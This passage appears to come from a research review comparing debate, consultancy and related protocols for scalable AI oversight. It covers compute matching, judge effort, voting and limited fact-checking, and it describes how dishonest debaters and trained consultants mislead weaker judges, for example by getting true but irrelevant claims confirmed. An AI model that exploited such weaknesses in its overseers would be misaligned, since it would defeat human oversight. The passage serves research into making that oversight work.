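Whether this argument holds depends on the protocol's purpose. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish using oversight to train a model to be honest from using it to check a deployed model. An overseer who uses best-of-16 for such a check has to generate all 16 drafts every time. The accuracy measured with best-of-16 is also that of a system that wrote 16 drafts, and nobody knows whether a trained debater writing one draft would match it.

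Elasky and Nakasako call best-of-N a loose proxy for reinforcement learning because choosing among speeches can't change the solutions that the speeches defend. It is also weak because selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of N. Reaching a pressure of 10 per argument would take about 60,000 drafts, while training can move a model that far from its starting point without generating nearly as many drafts for each argument. Best-of-N also uses a dummy reply, whereas debaters trained by self-play would face real opponents.

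Drafts should count toward a protocol's compute when the claim is about the protocol in use. When the claim is about training, researchers can reasonably leave drafts out of the compute per verdict, but they still need to report N and use the same N for debaters and consultants. If best-of-N selection stands in for training, comparing best-of-4 debaters with single-draft consultants amounts to comparing trained debaters with untrained consultants.

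## Total generation compute

Debate uses two models on each question, while ordinary consultancy uses one. Debate could outperform consultancy for that reason alone, since two attempts at a problem may find more than one attempt would. Researchers can test this by adding a second model to consultancy, or by giving both protocols the same total compute, however it is used within each.

Most experiments with judges add a second model, so they match speakers or turns rather than tokens. Equal-token tests are more common for multi-agent debate, which has no weaker judge.

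### Two speakers who never reply

Double consultancy keeps debate's two speakers but removes their replies to each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared it with debate on 433 hard QuALITY questions, with each speaker writing two arguments. The speakers were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

They also added an intermediate protocol called ensembled consultancy. The judge reads one consultancy for each answer separately and gives a probability each time. The average of the two probabilities decides the verdict.

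| | Consultancy | Ensembled consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments written | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge sees both sides together | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speakers can reply to each other | No | No | No | Yes |
| Judge accuracy | 68% | 72% | 75% | 77% |

The accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training.

Averaging helps when the judge leans towards whichever consultant it has just read. Suppose an unbiased judge would give answer A the probability p, and each consultant shifts the judge by c towards its own answer. The judge then gives A a probability of p + c after reading A's consultant and p − c after reading B's, so the average is

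½ × [(p + c) + (p − c)] = p

If p is 58% and c is 20 points, the judge sides with the consultant both times, giving 78% to A and then 62% to B. If the two are scored as ordinary consultancies, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, whereas ensembling them gives the single verdict A.

Seven of the nine points of debate's lead therefore appear without any interaction between the speakers. The number of arguments can't explain the last five points either, because ensembled consultancy, double consultancy and debate all use four. Debaters read slightly more than consultants, because each debater reads both opening arguments before writing its second and a consultant reads only its own, but the extra argument is very short compared with the story.

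Extra arguments probably don't explain the first four points either. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-round debates, and judges were about as accurate after these as after two-round debates. A one-round debate contains two arguments, the same number as a two-round consultancy, so with equal numbers of arguments, judges were right roughly 77% of the time with debate and 68% with consultancy. Having arguments for different answers seems to matter more than having more arguments.

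Ensembling could also be applied to older experiments. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy for both answers to each question, so they could calculate an ensembled score from their judges' probabilities without generating new arguments. The correction might be large, because Arnesen and colleagues point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

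The last two points of debate's lead may not come from replies. The researchers trained the consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent and the debaters to beat one, so the two protocols used different models. In the team's preliminary experiments with single-round debates, where nobody could reply, debate was significantly more accurate than ensembled consultancy but not than double consultancy (p = 0.38). A cleaner test of replies would use the trained debaters in both protocols and hide the debaters' arguments from each other in one of them.

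Replies may matter more on hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues asked an early version of their debater which answer it would rather defend. They counted a question as easy if the model chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| | Consultancy | Ensembled consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

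Debate led ordinary consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. Double consultancy closed almost all of that gap on the easy questions, but debate stayed 3.7 points ahead on the hard ones. The hard-question result is more relevant because oversight is mainly for questions that models get wrong. But it covers only about 150 questions, so the 3.7-point lead is uncertain.

### What remained after training

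Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became four points more accurate as the debaters trained (p < 0.000001), but they found no such trend for any form of consultancy. Debate's lead over double consultancy averaged two points, so it is probably wider for the fully trained models.

By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start, while consultants used 70% fewer quotations, although the consultants' trend was barely significant. 98% of what consultants quoted in their second argument had already appeared in their first. A second consultant with these habits gives the judge less new evidence than its word count suggests.

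The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they hadn't trained against, an ordinary GPT-4o. Across stages of training, debaters' win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the training judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had partly learned what appealed to the training judge in particular.

Training on debates also took more computation. To produce examples, one speaker wrote two versions of its opening argument, then two versions of its second argument for each opening. Including the opponent's arguments, this took nine arguments and produced three pairs to learn from. The same scheme without an opponent takes six arguments.

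This probably doesn't explain why consultancy failed to improve, because the consultants learned what their training rewarded. The judge sided with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end. More training might have made them more persuasive, but nothing suggests it would have made the judge more accurate.

### A second consultant on code

Elasky and colleagues tried a similar control on their programming problems. Two consultants each wrote a solution and defended it without seeing the other's work. They ran this control on the two pairings of Qwen models, and only the larger pairing had shown a gain from debate.

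| Speakers and judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Change (95% interval) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021 (−0.015 to +0.056) | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056 (−0.092 to −0.022) | about 0.69 |

The scores are macro-F1. The changes are from one consultant to two (p = 0.24 and p = 0.003). Readers could easily mistake them for the remaining gap between two consultants and debate, because the paper's main text quotes them to support the claim that a second consultant doesn't close that gap.

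With the larger pairing, the remaining gap is about 0.12. Even if the true benefit of a second consultant were at the top of its interval, debate would keep more than half of its lead. With the smaller pairing, debate had no lead, so the result shows only that another advocate can make a weak judge worse.

The control used the original judge prompt. Under the simpler prompt, debate's lead was only 7.3 points. If a second consultant added 2.1 points under that prompt too, debate would still lead by about five points, but if it added 5.6, the top of the interval, the lead would shrink to less than two.

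The judge's task also differs, because with two consultants the judge gives separate verdicts on two solutions instead of one, and the score covers both. When the researchers instead measured accuracy by round, the changes were smaller, at +0.4 points (p = 0.81) and −2.4 points (p = 0.087).

Elasky and colleagues call the control preliminary and did not run a version of it on ARC-AGI-2, where the other two gains from debate occurred. A debate on those puzzles used at most 1.5 times as many tokens as a consultancy, so adding a second consultant would probably give consultancy more compute than debate, which would make the control a strict test.

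Adding a second consultant closed most of the gap on QuALITY but little or none of it on code. This is probably because the second consultant had to defend the opposite answer on QuALITY, while on code it was another copy of the same model and could reach the same conclusion as the first.

Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems. If two copies succeeded or failed independently, one would be right and the other wrong on

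2 × 0.737 × 0.263 ≈ 39%

of problems. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the true share is probably lower. On most problems, then, either both solutions are right or both are wrong, and in the second case the judge reads two defences of wrong solutions and no criticism. A critic uses its computation to look for a fault in the solution the judge has to assess.

### When interaction made judges less accurate

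Jiang and colleagues studied disagreement resolution, the protocol in which speakers can change their minds, and also included double consultancy. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two different models disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the speakers.

The study matched the protocols by number of turns rather than tokens. Debates ran for five rounds, and the two consultants in double consultancy also wrote five turns each. Disagreement resolution allowed up to five turns but often used fewer, because it stopped when the speakers agreed, as they did in at least 96% of cases. It may still have used as many tokens, because in each turn the models also had to identify the central point in dispute and update their confidence.

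| | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge accuracy | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution was ahead of double consultancy in nine of the 12 combinations of speakers, judge and dataset, and debate was ahead in four. The paper's claim that the interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy is therefore true only of disagreement resolution.

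Choosing at random between the two speakers' answers would have scored 50%, so the debates gave these judges no useful guidance on average. Always choosing the speaker that was right more often would have scored 64.6%, more than any protocol, but the judges had no way of knowing which speaker that was.

At an equal number of turns, removing the replies from debate raised accuracy by almost eight points. Elasky and Nakasako's comparisons with two proposers support the same conclusion.

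The judge's instructions may explain part of the difference in Jiang and colleagues' results. The double consultancy prompt included instructions to check things such as units and definitions and to prefer arguments from first principles. The debate prompt had more general instructions about logic, consistency and evidence. A fair comparison should give both judges the same checklist.

### Self-consistency

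In multi-agent debate, researchers score the group's final answer, and nobody has to be persuaded. Early papers compared the group with a single answer from one model, which used far less computation. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, in which one model reasons through the question several times independently and researchers take its most common answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that most of nine attempts are right is

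P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), summed over k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine attempts. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 73% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right only 27% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so with enough attempts it simply returns that favourite. Accuracy then levels off at the share of questions on which the favourite is right.

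In an early comparison from 2023, Huang and colleagues tested debate against self-consistency on grade-school mathematics problems, giving both the same number of generations. Three agents debating for two rounds did no better than self-consistency, even though the count ignored the extra text that debating agents read. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* later found a similar pattern across 23 models.

### Equal thinking tokens

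*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* fixes the number of tokens that models may use for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers don't count towards this budget. A single model can use the whole budget in one attempt, while a group has to divide it. In the debate version, two models answer separately and criticize each other, and another call combines the results.

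The questions require a model to connect several facts, for example by finding a person's birthplace and then something about that place. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | +8.0 points |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | −3.0 |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | −1.8 |
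| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | −0.6 |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for either system to reason usefully, but debate may do better there because the debaters can still work through the question in the answers and critiques they write for each other. From 500 tokens up, the single model is slightly ahead on average, though by less than a point at the two largest budgets. Debate was still the most consistently strong of the five group designs.

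The single model often used much less than its budget. With 1,000 tokens available, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens when working alone. A group of agents solving the question in sequence wrote about 480 to 570. The group used more tokens but did no better, which strengthens the case for the single model.

The unused budget also means that the single model may have been able to do better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2,000 tokens, debate scored 44.8% on the harder dataset and the single model scored 41.2%. Prompting the single model to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering raised its score to 44.9%, which eliminated debate's lead.

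The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect single models to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that agents pass on after reading C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that has C could write the messages itself and then decide as the group would, so an ideal user of C can't do worse than the group.

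Real models use their context imperfectly. In another test with Qwen3-30B, the researchers replaced some of the context with random tokens. The single model did better when they replaced 30% of it, but the sequential group did clearly better at 70%. Breaking a problem into steps can therefore help when a model struggles to separate useful material from noise.

### Equal running time

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about groups. They tested 34 configurations, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They estimated running time instead of counting tokens, using the number of calculations and the time needed to move the model's weights from memory.

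They also included mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model answer the question and several more each read all the answers and write an improved one. The second step can repeat over further layers before a final copy combines the results.

| Method | Best accuracy | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% | 1 attempt |
| Self-consistency | 68.7% | 10 attempts |
| Debate | 70.0% | 4 agents, 2 rounds |
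| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% | 5 models, 4 layers |

The budgets went up to about 20 times the compute used for one answer. With comparable compute, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Self-consistency had levelled off at around ten samples, so drawing more would not have closed the gap.

Debate's lead is small for a test of 1,000 questions. If the scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±4 points. Using the same questions for both methods narrows the interval, but it would still be about ±2 points if the two methods differed in correctness on 10% of the questions. Each score is also the best from many configurations. Debate and mixture-of-agents had more chances to score high by luck because they had two settings to vary, while self-consistency had one.

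In debate, accuracy rose as the number of agents increased to four, but extra rounds lowered it with two agents and had no noticeable effect with more. Self-refinement, in which one model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own answer, did worse than answering once. Much of debate's gain may therefore come from having several independent attempts, with a single exchange adding a little.

### Why the conclusions differ

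The choice of compute measure can't explain the disagreement. Debate lost when compute was counted in thinking tokens, even though that count should favor debate because it leaves out the text that debaters have to reread. Debate outperformed self-consistency under Wunderlich and colleagues' estimates, which assign more compute to longer debates because the agents process a longer context.

The size of the budget is a more likely reason. A fixed total leaves each call in a debate with fewer tokens for reasoning. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, a 960-token limit allowed an average of 137 tokens for each of the debate's seven calls, while each of three voters could use 320. Wunderlich and colleagues instead started with the compute needed for a full answer and added more answers, so the agents didn't have to shorten their reasoning. Debate also almost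 caught up with the single model when the thinking budget reached 5,000 tokens.

The baselines also differ. Most of the models in the thinking-token study can make good use of extra computation in one long chain of reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B was not built to reason at length before answering, so researchers have to use the extra computation to generate more answers. A group that beats a vote among those short answers may therefore be no better than one long attempt by a newer model.

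Discussion can help agents notice a mistake on a multiple-choice problem, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from every copy of the model. This may be why groups gained less on questions that depend on chains of facts.

### What applies when a weaker judge decides

These studies measure whether a group of models can find the answer, while oversight experiments measure whether a weaker judge can recognize it. A group whose answers don't improve with discussion could still produce a transcript that helps the judge.

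A judge who can't check the answers can't rely on majority voting to find the right one. In a debate with assigned answers, the vote is always tied at one each. In open consultancy, the judge could ask ten copies of the model and accept the most common answer. This would probably score well on Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, because their consultants usually preferred the right answer. But the judge would still only be trusting the model, with more compute. If the model makes the same mistake each time or is consistently deceptive, the wrong answer wins the vote and the judge has no way to notice.

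The judge could instead read several independent consultancies and take the majority of its own verdicts. This fails if the consultancies all defend the same wrong answer. A judge that wrongly believes 60% of such consultancies would reach the wrong majority verdict 73% of the time after reading nine. The consultancies need to cover both answers, as they do in ensembled consultancy, so that protocol is the closest counterpart to self-consistency when a judge decides. Researchers who want to show that interaction is worth the extra compute should compare debate with ensembled consultancy as well as with a single consultancy.

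The information-theoretic argument doesn't carry over directly either. It compares the group with a model that can use the whole context, and the judge can't. If J is what the judge knows alone and M is the transcript, then

I(Y; J, M) ≥ I(Y; J)

so an ideal judge never loses by reading the transcript. Real judges can lose, as Qwen3-4B did when it read a second consultant. The inequality also doesn't tell researchers whether a debate or two consultancies will contain more useful information.

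Results from multi-agent systems with a strong judge are even less relevant. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, As Sami and Licato (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the arguments of smaller models. On general-knowledge questions, this helped the weaker speakers most, as the researchers expected with such a strong judge. In oversight, the speakers are more capable than the judge, so the judge has no extra ability that could help them.

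The practice of fixing the budget does carry over. In a three-round debate with 100-word arguments and 150 words of hidden reasoning before each one, the speakers write 1,500 words. A single consultant can use the same amount by writing 200-word arguments and reasoning for 300 words before each:

1 × 3 × (200 + 300) = 1,500 words

The judge reads 600 words in both debate and consultancy, but the debaters process the source text twice as often as the consultant. On tasks with long documents, the consultant should therefore get a larger reasoning budget.

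Researchers should run this test with both assigned and open consultancy. A consultant assigned a wrong answer may use the extra reasoning to mislead the judge more effectively. In open consultancy, the consultant can use it to choose a better answer before arguing.

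## The judge's reading, time and compute

Oversight protocols exist because the judge doesn't have time to check everything. In the QuALITY experiments, a person with enough time could ignore the speakers and read the story. At 240 words a minute, a story of about 5,000 words takes 21 minutes and a 900-word transcript takes less than four. The transcript is meant to produce a verdict almost as good as one from reading the story, in a fraction of the time. On real tasks a full check might take days, so a protocol could save much more time.

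Judge effort is how much a judge reads, how long they take, how many questions they ask and, for a model, how many reasoning tokens it uses to reach a verdict. If judges work harder under debate than under consultancy, the extra work could explain their better verdicts, even when word counts are equal.

### Equal words and unequal minutes

Judges usually reread parts of a transcript. In the debate about Teena, a judge who reaches the rebuttal about dinner has to go back to the first round to check what the quoted lecture showed. In a consultancy, the judge has no second account to compare but has to guess what the consultant might be hiding and think of questions that would reveal it.

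People seem to find consultancies harder to judge than debates. Of the 16 judges who answered the survey by Khan and colleagues, 75% said debates were easier and 19% saw no difference. The judges who worked with Michael and colleagues also found consultancies harder, because they couldn't tell whether a consultant was lying or holding something back. Debates aren't necessarily quicker to judge, though.

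Judges' mistakes provide a rough check on whether debates overload them. Khan and colleagues attributed 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates to inattentiveness, and 11% in consultancies. But judges were wrong in only 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies, so inattentiveness led to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues gives about 6% and 5%. Debates therefore don't seem to strain a judge's attention much more than consultancies do.

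### Judges who decide when to stop

Most experiments fix the number of rounds, but Michael and colleagues let the judge choose it. Their 19 participants, 12 from New York University's debate team, took turns as speakers and judges. Per round, each debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant could write up to 1,500, including up to 500 of quotation, so a full round contained the same amount of text in both protocols. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could write questions or comments, and then either continued or ended the session.

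Without some cost for continuing, a judge could go on until the speakers had quoted most of the story. The researchers therefore scored judges by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The score is never above zero, and a judge who stops immediately at 50% gets −1. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average.

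Suppose a judge has continued once and assigns 80% probability to the right answer. Stopping now scores log₂(0.8) − 0.05 = −0.37. If two more rounds raise the probability to 95%, the score rises to log₂(0.95) − 0.15 = −0.22. If the two rounds change nothing, it falls to −0.47. A judge who stops after one continuation with 80% on the wrong answer scores −2.37, so confident mistakes lower the score far more than extra rounds do.

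The judge doesn't know which answer is right and has to decide by the expected score. For a judge whose confidence c matches how often they are right, this is

expected score = c × log₂(c) + (1 − c) × log₂(1 − c) − 0.05 × t

Going from 90% to 92% confidence adds 0.07, more than enough to justify another round, but going from 50% to 60% adds only 0.03, which is too little. A judge who looked just one round ahead would abandon a slow consultancy at the start, even if several more rounds would have settled the question.

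The table shows results for human speakers and GPT-4. The totals are the average number of rounds multiplied by the average number of characters per round, so they are approximate.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Characters per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
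| Total characters | about 3,560 | about 4,020 | about 4,510 | about 3,890 |
| New quotation per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

With human speakers, debate was more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04) and shorter. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). Measured in characters, debates were about 89% as long, because debaters used more of their allowance in each round. The penalty has the same weakness as the 68% figure, since it is the same for a full round and a half-empty one.

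Extra reading can't explain debate's lead here, because judges read less in debates than in consultancies. They also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8%. This reduction in reading depended on skilled debaters. When GPT-4 argued, debates contained about 16% more text than consultancies, and judges were no more accurate.

Judges scored 0.35 higher in human debate than in consultancy. Consultancies lasted 1.3 rounds longer, but at a penalty of 0.05 bits per round, this accounts for only 0.065 of the gap. Most of it came from the judges' final probabilities. Each round of human debate gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information about the answer, while the other three settings gave 0.01 or less. That is less than the penalty, so judges in those settings would on average have scored better by giving both answers 50% at the start.

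### What stopping does to the comparison

When the judge chooses the length, both accuracy and effort depend on the protocol. A comparison is easy to interpret if one protocol gives more accurate verdicts with less effort, as human debate did. If debate had been more accurate but longer, the extra rounds might have explained the improvement, and researchers would have needed a second experiment with a fixed length to find out.

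The size of the penalty also affects the result. A higher penalty would have pushed judges to stop sooner, which might have hurt consultancy more because its information arrived slowly. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 after pilot sessions and used it throughout. Repeating the experiment with penalties such as 0.02 and 0.10 would show whether the ranking depends on the penalty.

Judges can also stop too early. In 25% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the session after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could reply to the new reasoning. The corresponding figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%. The researchers suspect that the tedium of reading another round discouraged judges from continuing, in addition to the official penalty.

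Stopping too soon probably made debate's lead look smaller. Each protocol had about 25 mistaken verdicts, and judges had stopped too soon in about eight of them in debate and three in consultancy. If longer sessions had corrected all of these early mistakes, accuracy would have risen to about 89% in debate and 77% in consultancy. These figures are upper limits. The researchers reviewed only the wrong verdicts, so nobody knows how many correct early verdicts would have become wrong in longer sessions. Requiring one more round after the first, or after the judge has a change of mind, would be a simple way to test the effect of stopping early.

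The debates and consultancies differed in more than length. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the mix of judges had changed by then. A statistical model that allowed for each judge's skill still found a significant difference between the protocols, though barely (p = 0.0487). For a judge of average skill, the estimated accuracy was about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy. Separate checks found little sign that the choice of stories or questions drove the results.

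Controlling for the judge's identity doesn't control for practice. By the time the team held regular feedback sessions, the judges already had plenty of experience with debates but were still learning to judge consultancies. They advised each other on how to question a consultant, for example by asking for the text around a quotation or for evidence against the other answer. Judges with equal practice in both protocols might have needed fewer rounds of consultancy, or got more information from them.

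### The same human input in both protocols

Khan and colleagues gave their judges more even practice. Training covered all the protocols equally, and in the main experiment each judge gave about the same number of verdicts under each. They also separated the effect of the protocol from the effect of the judge's participation by running two versions of both protocols:

| | Who comments or asks questions between rounds | Who gives the verdict |
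|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Person |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Person |
| Interactive debate | Person | Person |
| Interactive consultancy | Person | Person |

In the static versions, no person intervenes before the verdict, so human input is equal in that sense, but the time spent on each verdict can still vary.

Debate beat consultancy in both the static and interactive versions. Accuracy was identical in the two versions of debate and did not differ significantly between the two versions of consultancy. Debate's lead therefore doesn't depend on people asking debaters better questions than they ask consultants. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with a human questioner made little difference, so a weak questioner probably isn't why static consultancy did worse than debate.

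The researchers found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the speakers towards whatever is still unclear. Interaction didn't help model judges either. On a larger set of 400 questions, letting GPT-4-Turbo comment during a debate lowered accuracy. If questions don't improve verdicts, leaving them out saves the judge from writing them and waiting for replies. But the result may not hold for every kind of task. The debaters in these experiments could quote the decisive passage without being asked, while on an unfamiliar technical problem a judge might need to ask what a term means before the arguments make sense.

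### Few figures in minutes

Published figures for judging time are sparse. Michael and colleagues measured rounds and characters. Khan and colleagues report total hours for all their verdicts, an average of more than nine minutes each. Reading 900 words takes less than half that time, so judges probably spent much of it rereading, comparing quotations, waiting and writing the explanation required for every verdict. Neither set of figures shows whether a debate takes longer to judge than a consultancy.

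A later study with human judges comes closer to measuring time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could question a language model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer, much as in double consultancy. They were right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The median time for the four questions was 29 minutes, or about seven minutes each, but this figure combines both groups, so it's unclear whether reading the two arguments lengthened the task or replaced some of the questioning.

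The researchers thought seven minutes might be too short, so in their second experiment they asked 106 people to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online, or 16 hours in all. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

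Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. More time can evidently strengthen a judge's mistaken first impression. Giving one protocol's judges more time may therefore help or hurt that protocol in a comparison, and researchers can't assume which.

The time rules changed between the first and second waves. In the first, anyone who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking GPT-4's claims. In the second, people could stop when they were sure, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. The list of points appeared to lower accuracy in the first wave (72% against 74%, p = 0.027) but not in the second (75% against 74%). The time rule may not be responsible for this difference, because different people took part and the pay also changed. The difference is still a reason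 to report time rules as part of the protocol.

### Repeated votes

A model judge can read the same transcript several times and take the majority of its verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo, sampled at a fairly high temperature and reasoning in writing before each verdict. Three votes raised accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points, removing about a fifth of the errors, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, extra votes lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

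As in self-consistency, voting strengthens whatever the judge already leans towards. Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Accuracy with one vote is ½ × (90% + 30%) = 60%. If the judge instead takes the majority of three independent votes, it accepts 97.2% of the right answers and 78.4% of the wrong ones, so accuracy falls to ½ × (97.2% + 21.6%) = 59.4% for three times the work. In debate, voting helps when the judge leans towards the right answer on most transcripts and errs mainly by chance.

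Pooling verdicts from different people worked better. Khan and colleagues had four to eight human verdicts for each question under each protocol. Combining them, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Accuracy in consultancy also rose, which it had not done with the model judge.

This is probably because the pooled verdicts came from different transcripts. The researchers generated a new debate or consultancy for each human verdict and chose the consultant's answer at random each time. Pooling several consultancies on one question therefore usually combined arguments for both answers, much as ensembled consultancy does. The model judge had only reread one consultant's case. A study that uses repeated votes should state whether the votes share a transcript, since the two procedures can have opposite effects on consultancy.

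Pooling also takes a lot of judge time. Six verdicts at nine minutes each take 54 minutes, long enough for one person to read the whole story twice. Comparing six pooled verdicts on debates with a single verdict on a consultancy would mix the effect of the protocol with the effect of the number of judges.

Judging both answer orders to control for position bias is another form of repetition. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times. Randomizing the order, as the researchers did with human judges, removes the bias on average with half the judging, but adds noise. The second reading counts as judge effort if an overseer would combine the two verdicts to reach a decision, and otherwise only as part of running the experiment.

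### Reasoning before the verdict

Current models can reason at length before answering, so two judges who read the same transcript may differ greatly in how much they reason. The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps under every protocol. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents a set of tasks, none involving debates, on which models can become less accurate as they reason for longer, although their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high.

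Older results from Khan and colleagues also suggest that the kind of reasoning matters. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo to give only the correct letter made it a better judge of debates, but training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse. The researchers think that such models find it difficult to weigh arguments and that copying human explanations doesn't teach them how. Showing GPT-4-Turbo up to four example debates with the right answers added about 6 points, more than three votes did. Each example could be up to 1,600 tokens long, so four could add 6,400 tokens to what the judge reads for every verdict. A judge prompt with examples for debate but none for consultancy would give debate a sizeable advantage that doesn't come from having an opponent.

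A protocol can also change how much the judge checks. Elasky and colleagues reviewed how judges used the arguments on code and logic problems. In the two model pairings where debate didn't help, the share of cases in which the judge verified the solution fell by tens of percentage points once a critic spoke. These judges had more text to read and verified solutions less often, so an equal limit on reasoning tokens would not have made their checking equal.

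*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that an evaluation score depends on the whole procedure, including its stopping rules and calls to a judge, and that methods such as voting and ranking by a judge may not gain equally from more compute. For oversight, the useful test would give the same judge several reasoning budgets under each protocol, but such tests are hard to find. A judge that reasons for longer plausibly benefits most from debate, because it has conflicting claims to check. However, it might also learn to recognize when a lone consultant is misleading it, which would narrow the gap between debate and consultancy.

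### A few checks can mislead

Some judges can do more than read the debate. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional worlds for three rounds, and the judge could then ask an oracle a limited number of factual questions. The oracle, another copy of the model with access to the world's description, replied that the text supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't address it. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B one. The table shows how often the debater defending the wrong answer won, over 318 debates in each condition.

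| Queries allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges erred more often with one, two or five queries than with none. The increase is clear for the 70B judge, but for the 8B judge only the increase with two queries is distinguishable from chance. With 20 queries the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to show that 20 queries are better than none.

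Two kinds of oracle error explain most of the damage. In the first, the oracle wrongly rejected a statement by the honest debater. For example, one text said that a group had paid a penalty and didn't mention any dispute, but when the judge asked whether the group had paid "without dispute", the oracle answered no. In the second, the oracle confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and the judge then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The first error was more common with the larger judge and the second with the smaller one.

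A better oracle would prevent many of the first kind. The second is a danger for any judge who can check only a few claims, including a person with ten minutes and a search engine. Since the experiment didn't include consultancy, it can't show whether limited checking would change the ranking of protocols. Researchers who allow checks should give every protocol the same number of checks and also run each protocol without them.

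### Controls for judge effort

The simplest control is a fixed time limit, which is easy to explain and enforce, but judges under one protocol may use less of it than judges under another. The limit can also be too short for one protocol to work. At 240 words a minute, a judge could not finish reading a 900-word transcript once in three minutes, and a debate might suffer more because its best evidence often comes in the rebuttals. Testing limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes would show whether the ranking of protocols changes as judges get more time.

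Parrish and colleagues limited judges' access to the source, giving them 90 seconds with the story as well as the debaters' arguments. Michael and colleagues point out that the judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. That could hide a real difference between protocols.

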